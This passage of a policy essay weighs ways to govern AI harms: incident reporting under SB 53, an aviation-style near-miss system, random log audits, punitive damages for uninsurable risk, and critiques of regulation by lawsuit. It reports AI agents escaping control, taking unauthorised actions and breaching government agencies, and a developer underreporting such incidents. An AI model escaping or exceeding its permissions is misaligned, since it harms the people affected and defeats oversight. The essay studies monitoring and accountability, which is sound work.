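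So far the opposite problem looks more likely. No incident report filed under SB 53 appears to have become public by early December 2026, and one probably never will in its original form, because the law exempts these reports from public records requests. Cal OES's *Reports to the Legislature* listed no summary of them in August. Cal OES must produce yearly summaries starting in January 2027, but only with anonymised and aggregated information. Because only a handful of companies train frontier models, officials may have to leave out a lot to stop readers from guessing which one had the incident. New York's reporting duty has not started, and there is no sign of a public report under the EU's rules.

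A summary that lists no incidents would be weak evidence that none happened. *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) describes a mandatory record that was wrongly empty one year, when state agencies reported no high-risk automated systems. The next year they reported six.

Failing to report incidents costs companies little when enforcement is weak. The US Chemical Safety Board has required companies to report serious accidental releases since 2020. A California utility paid the first penalty under the rule, $45,273, for failing to report a 2023 injury, according to Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board announces 'first-ever enforcement action' on reporting rule*.

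Even a well-enforced reporting duty can skew the data in a new way. If developers must report escapes by AI agents but not children's dependence on chatbots, researchers will have good data on escapes and very little on dependence. A possible sign of this skew is that studies and bills start to concentrate on the reportable harms while surveys show no change in the others.

### Near misses on the aviation model

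In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but no national system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can generally avoid an FAA penalty, but accidents and crimes are not covered. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year.

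Copying aviation's approach for AI would mean sending reports to a body that neither sues nor fines developers, and offering some protection for prompt reports of events that hurt nobody, such as a two-and-a-half-hour escape. The main drawback is that regulators would give up some penalties, including a few that companies deserved. Anonymity would also be harder to protect than in aviation, because the technical details of an escape might identify the developer.

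Pilots report partly because their licences are at risk, an incentive AI engineers lack because they have no licences. SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but an engineer might reasonably doubt that this covers a minor escape. It would be a bad sign if reports came only from companies' legal departments, or only about events the press was about to reveal.

Nobody should use such reports to measure how common a failure is. NASA gives the same warning about its own data, because reporting is voluntary and some people report far more readily than others.

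### Exposure figures and random audits

Regulators would also need exposure figures, such as the number of agent runs each quarter, split by whether the agent could reach the internet, spend money or change files. Companies will object that usage figures help their competitors, so a regulator might publish only ranges. Companies could also inflate the figures, for example by splitting each task into two runs, which would halve their apparent incident rate. A sudden jump in runs without a matching rise in computing use would therefore be suspicious. Mengesha and colleagues note that there is still no agreed way to compare AI incident data over time, which makes common definitions more urgent.

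Random audits can show how many incidents a company has missed or withheld, because auditors choose which logs to read without waiting for a complaint. Reports and exposure figures do not show this. The American tax authority similarly audits random returns to estimate how much tax goes unpaid.

Suppose a developer has 10 million agent runs in a year. Auditors read the logs of 10,000 runs chosen at random and find five unauthorised actions, two of which the company had reported. Multiplying five by 1,000 gives an estimate of about 5,000 such actions in the year, and the two reported cases suggest that the company reports about 40% of them. With only five cases, the total could plausibly be from 1,600 to 11,700, and the 40% is even less certain. Still, the audit gives an estimate of the share of harms that are recorded, which no incident database can provide.

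Auditing a random sample of runs works badly for rare events. If 80 of 10 million runs ended in an escape, a random 10,000 would contain 0.08 escapes on average, so auditors would probably find none. They would find more by sampling the riskiest runs more heavily. If all 80 escapes came from 100,000 runs with wide access, a random 10,000 of those would contain about eight.

Newsom's September order asked officials to consider stationing independent verifiers inside developers' labs for periodic audits. Officials must publish the criteria for approving verifiers by May 2027. It will matter whether verifiers can choose which logs they inspect, because a developer could leave out incidents. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports the state's claim that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents.

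Audits cost more than reports, and the logs contain users' private data. An auditor paid by the developer may also be too lenient. If auditors never find an incident that the developer had not already reported, either the developer's monitoring is excellent or the audits are too weak.

### Charging for large risks in small cases

Better records alone do not give a developer a reason to prevent a disaster whose damages would exceed its assets. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages to reflect an uninsurable risk when a system causes a smaller harm that reveals it. He calls a risk uninsurable if the harm would be too large for the developer or its insurer to pay for.

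Take, with invented figures, a developer worth $10 billion. Its agents cause ten incidents a year that cost $5 million each, and they carry a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. After a catastrophe the victims could collect at most $10 billion, so $990 billion would go unpaid. The expected unpaid harm is

1/1,000 × $990 billion = $990 million a year.

Spread over the ten incidents, that comes to $99 million each in punitive damages, on top of the $5 million in compensation. Now consider a precaution that would halve both the small incidents and the chance of catastrophe. The most that the developer would spend on it is half its expected liability:

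- without punitive damages, ½ × (10 × $5 million + $10 million) = $30 million;
- with them, ½ × (10 × $104 million + $10 million) = $525 million.

The precaution is worth exactly $525 million to society, so the developer would take it whenever it was worth taking.

Three rules in American law stand in the way. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, a requirement that Weil would drop. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the ratio here is almost 20. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a company for harm to people outside the case. A legislature could change the first rule but not the other two, which are constitutional limits.

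Someone also has to estimate the chance of catastrophe. A jury that put it at 1 in 10,000 would award $9.9 million per incident instead of $99 million, and the evidence about a deleted database would not show which figure was right.

The developer might also address only the small incidents, since a patch that halved them would save it $520 million even if the catastrophe remained just as likely. Weil tries to prevent this by making the award larger for the kinds of harm whose prevention would also reduce the uninsurable risk, but a court would then need to understand the failure in some detail.

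Selection weakens the proposal too. If only two of the ten victims ever sued, the most the developer would spend would fall from $525 million to $109 million. A court could raise each award fivefold to compensate, but only if it knew how many victims had not sued. And a company that faces $99 million for one small incident has a strong reason not to report the next. If voluntary reports fell sharply after the first large award, the remedy would be reducing the information it depends on.

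### The case against regulating by lawsuit

Some critics would rather reduce the role of lawsuits than improve it. *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes regulation by litigation as "selection bias producing fragmentary, delayed signals". It argues that many AI claims never reach a court, and that the rest take so long that the technology has changed by the time a court sets a precedent. Several companies may have built, adapted and deployed the same system, so none can easily predict what it will have to pay for. Large companies can bear this uncertainty better than small ones.

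The institute also says that 70 to 80 cents of every dollar in the tort system goes to lawyers and administration. That looks too high, because the US Chamber of Commerce's legal institute, which campaigns for limits on lawsuits, estimated that claimants received 53 cents of each dollar in 2020.

R Street would rely instead on transparency scaled to risk, standards that industry develops, supervised trials of new products and quicker ways to settle ordinary disputes. It would reserve courts for serious misconduct and for enforcing agreed standards. It also wants incident reporting, so it disagrees with supporters of litigation partly about what would make companies report honestly.

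The best reply is that lawsuits force companies to disclose information they would otherwise keep private. Lawsuits in the 1990s made public tens of millions of pages of the tobacco industry's internal documents, although R Street lists tobacco among the failures of litigation. In California, the attorney general's investigation and suit produced the figure of more than 80 escapes by agents, while the compulsory reporting system has so far given the public no information about such escapes.

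R Street is right that settlements and confidentiality orders keep much of what lawsuits uncover from the public. Judges could reduce this by refusing to seal evidence about risks to the public, though companies might then settle before discovery. Reporting duties and lawsuits also work better together, because a false report is much riskier for a company that may later have to hand over its logs.

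### What judges can do

A judge who worries that a case is unusual can decide it narrowly, as the Third Circuit did in the ROSS case, but this causes the delay that Wilf-Townsend warns about. If later judges keep treating each narrow ruling as irrelevant, such rulings no longer develop the law.

Faster rulings reduce the harm caused by delay. A federal trial judge can ask an appeals court to decide an important legal question before the case ends. The judge in the ROSS case did so, but the appeal decision still came 19 months after the trial judge's ruling. Early rulings are also riskier because they rest on fewer facts. Frequent reversals would suggest that judges were ruling too soon.

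Judges can also influence which cases come first. When many similar suits are pending, a court often tries a few as tests to help both sides estimate what the rest are worth. If the lawyers choose the test cases, each side picks the ones that favor it most. A federal appeals court objected to this in *In re Chevron* (1997), where the plan was to try the claims of 15 people chosen by each side and apply some of the findings to about 3,000 people. The judge in the coordinated ChatGPT suits could choose test cases at random within groups, such as deaths, delusions and medical advice. Random choice may waste a trial on a weak claim, and the parties can still settle the selected cases. If the defendant settles every strong one, the remaining trials will make the pending claims look weaker than they are.

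Outside briefs, which people with no direct stake file to inform the court, are an easy way to show a judge situations other than the one in the case. In a suit over whether OpenAI should have warned the police about a user, a brief could explain what the same rule would require of a developer whose AI agent had entered a hospital's network. But organised interests write most of these briefs, and nobody cross-examines the writers, so a judge who relies on a factual claim that appears only in such a brief is still relying on an unrepresentative source.

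### What legislators can do

Legislators can require officials to check regularly whether a law still covers the right things, as SB 53 does. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the Department of Technology may advise on which companies the law should cover. The yearly review, due from 2027, covers the definitions of frontier models and developers, but not the definition of a critical safety incident, the definition that failed in July. In the EU, the Commission must consider every year whether to change the AI Act's lists of high-risk uses and banned practices.

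A useful review of a law's scope would start by using surveys and audits to find harms missing from the records, without waiting for the next scandal. This takes staff time, and legislators can ignore the findings. If every addition to the law's scope follows a famous case, the review is reproducing the same selection effect.

An expiry date goes further, because the law lapses unless legislators renew it. Utah passed an AI law in 2024 that was due to expire in May 2025, then extended it to July 2027. An expiry date gives legislators a reason to revisit a rule they wrote around one early case. It also makes companies reluctant to spend money on complying with a rule that may lapse, and it lets opponents end the rule by doing nothing. If legislators renew the law without a hearing or new evidence, the date has become a formality.

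Expiry dates suit laws on common harms, such as the companion chatbot rules, because a few years of use should produce enough evidence to judge them. They suit laws on catastrophic risk much less well, because five years without a catastrophe would be little evidence of whether such a law was needed, but legislators might well take it as proof that the law was not.
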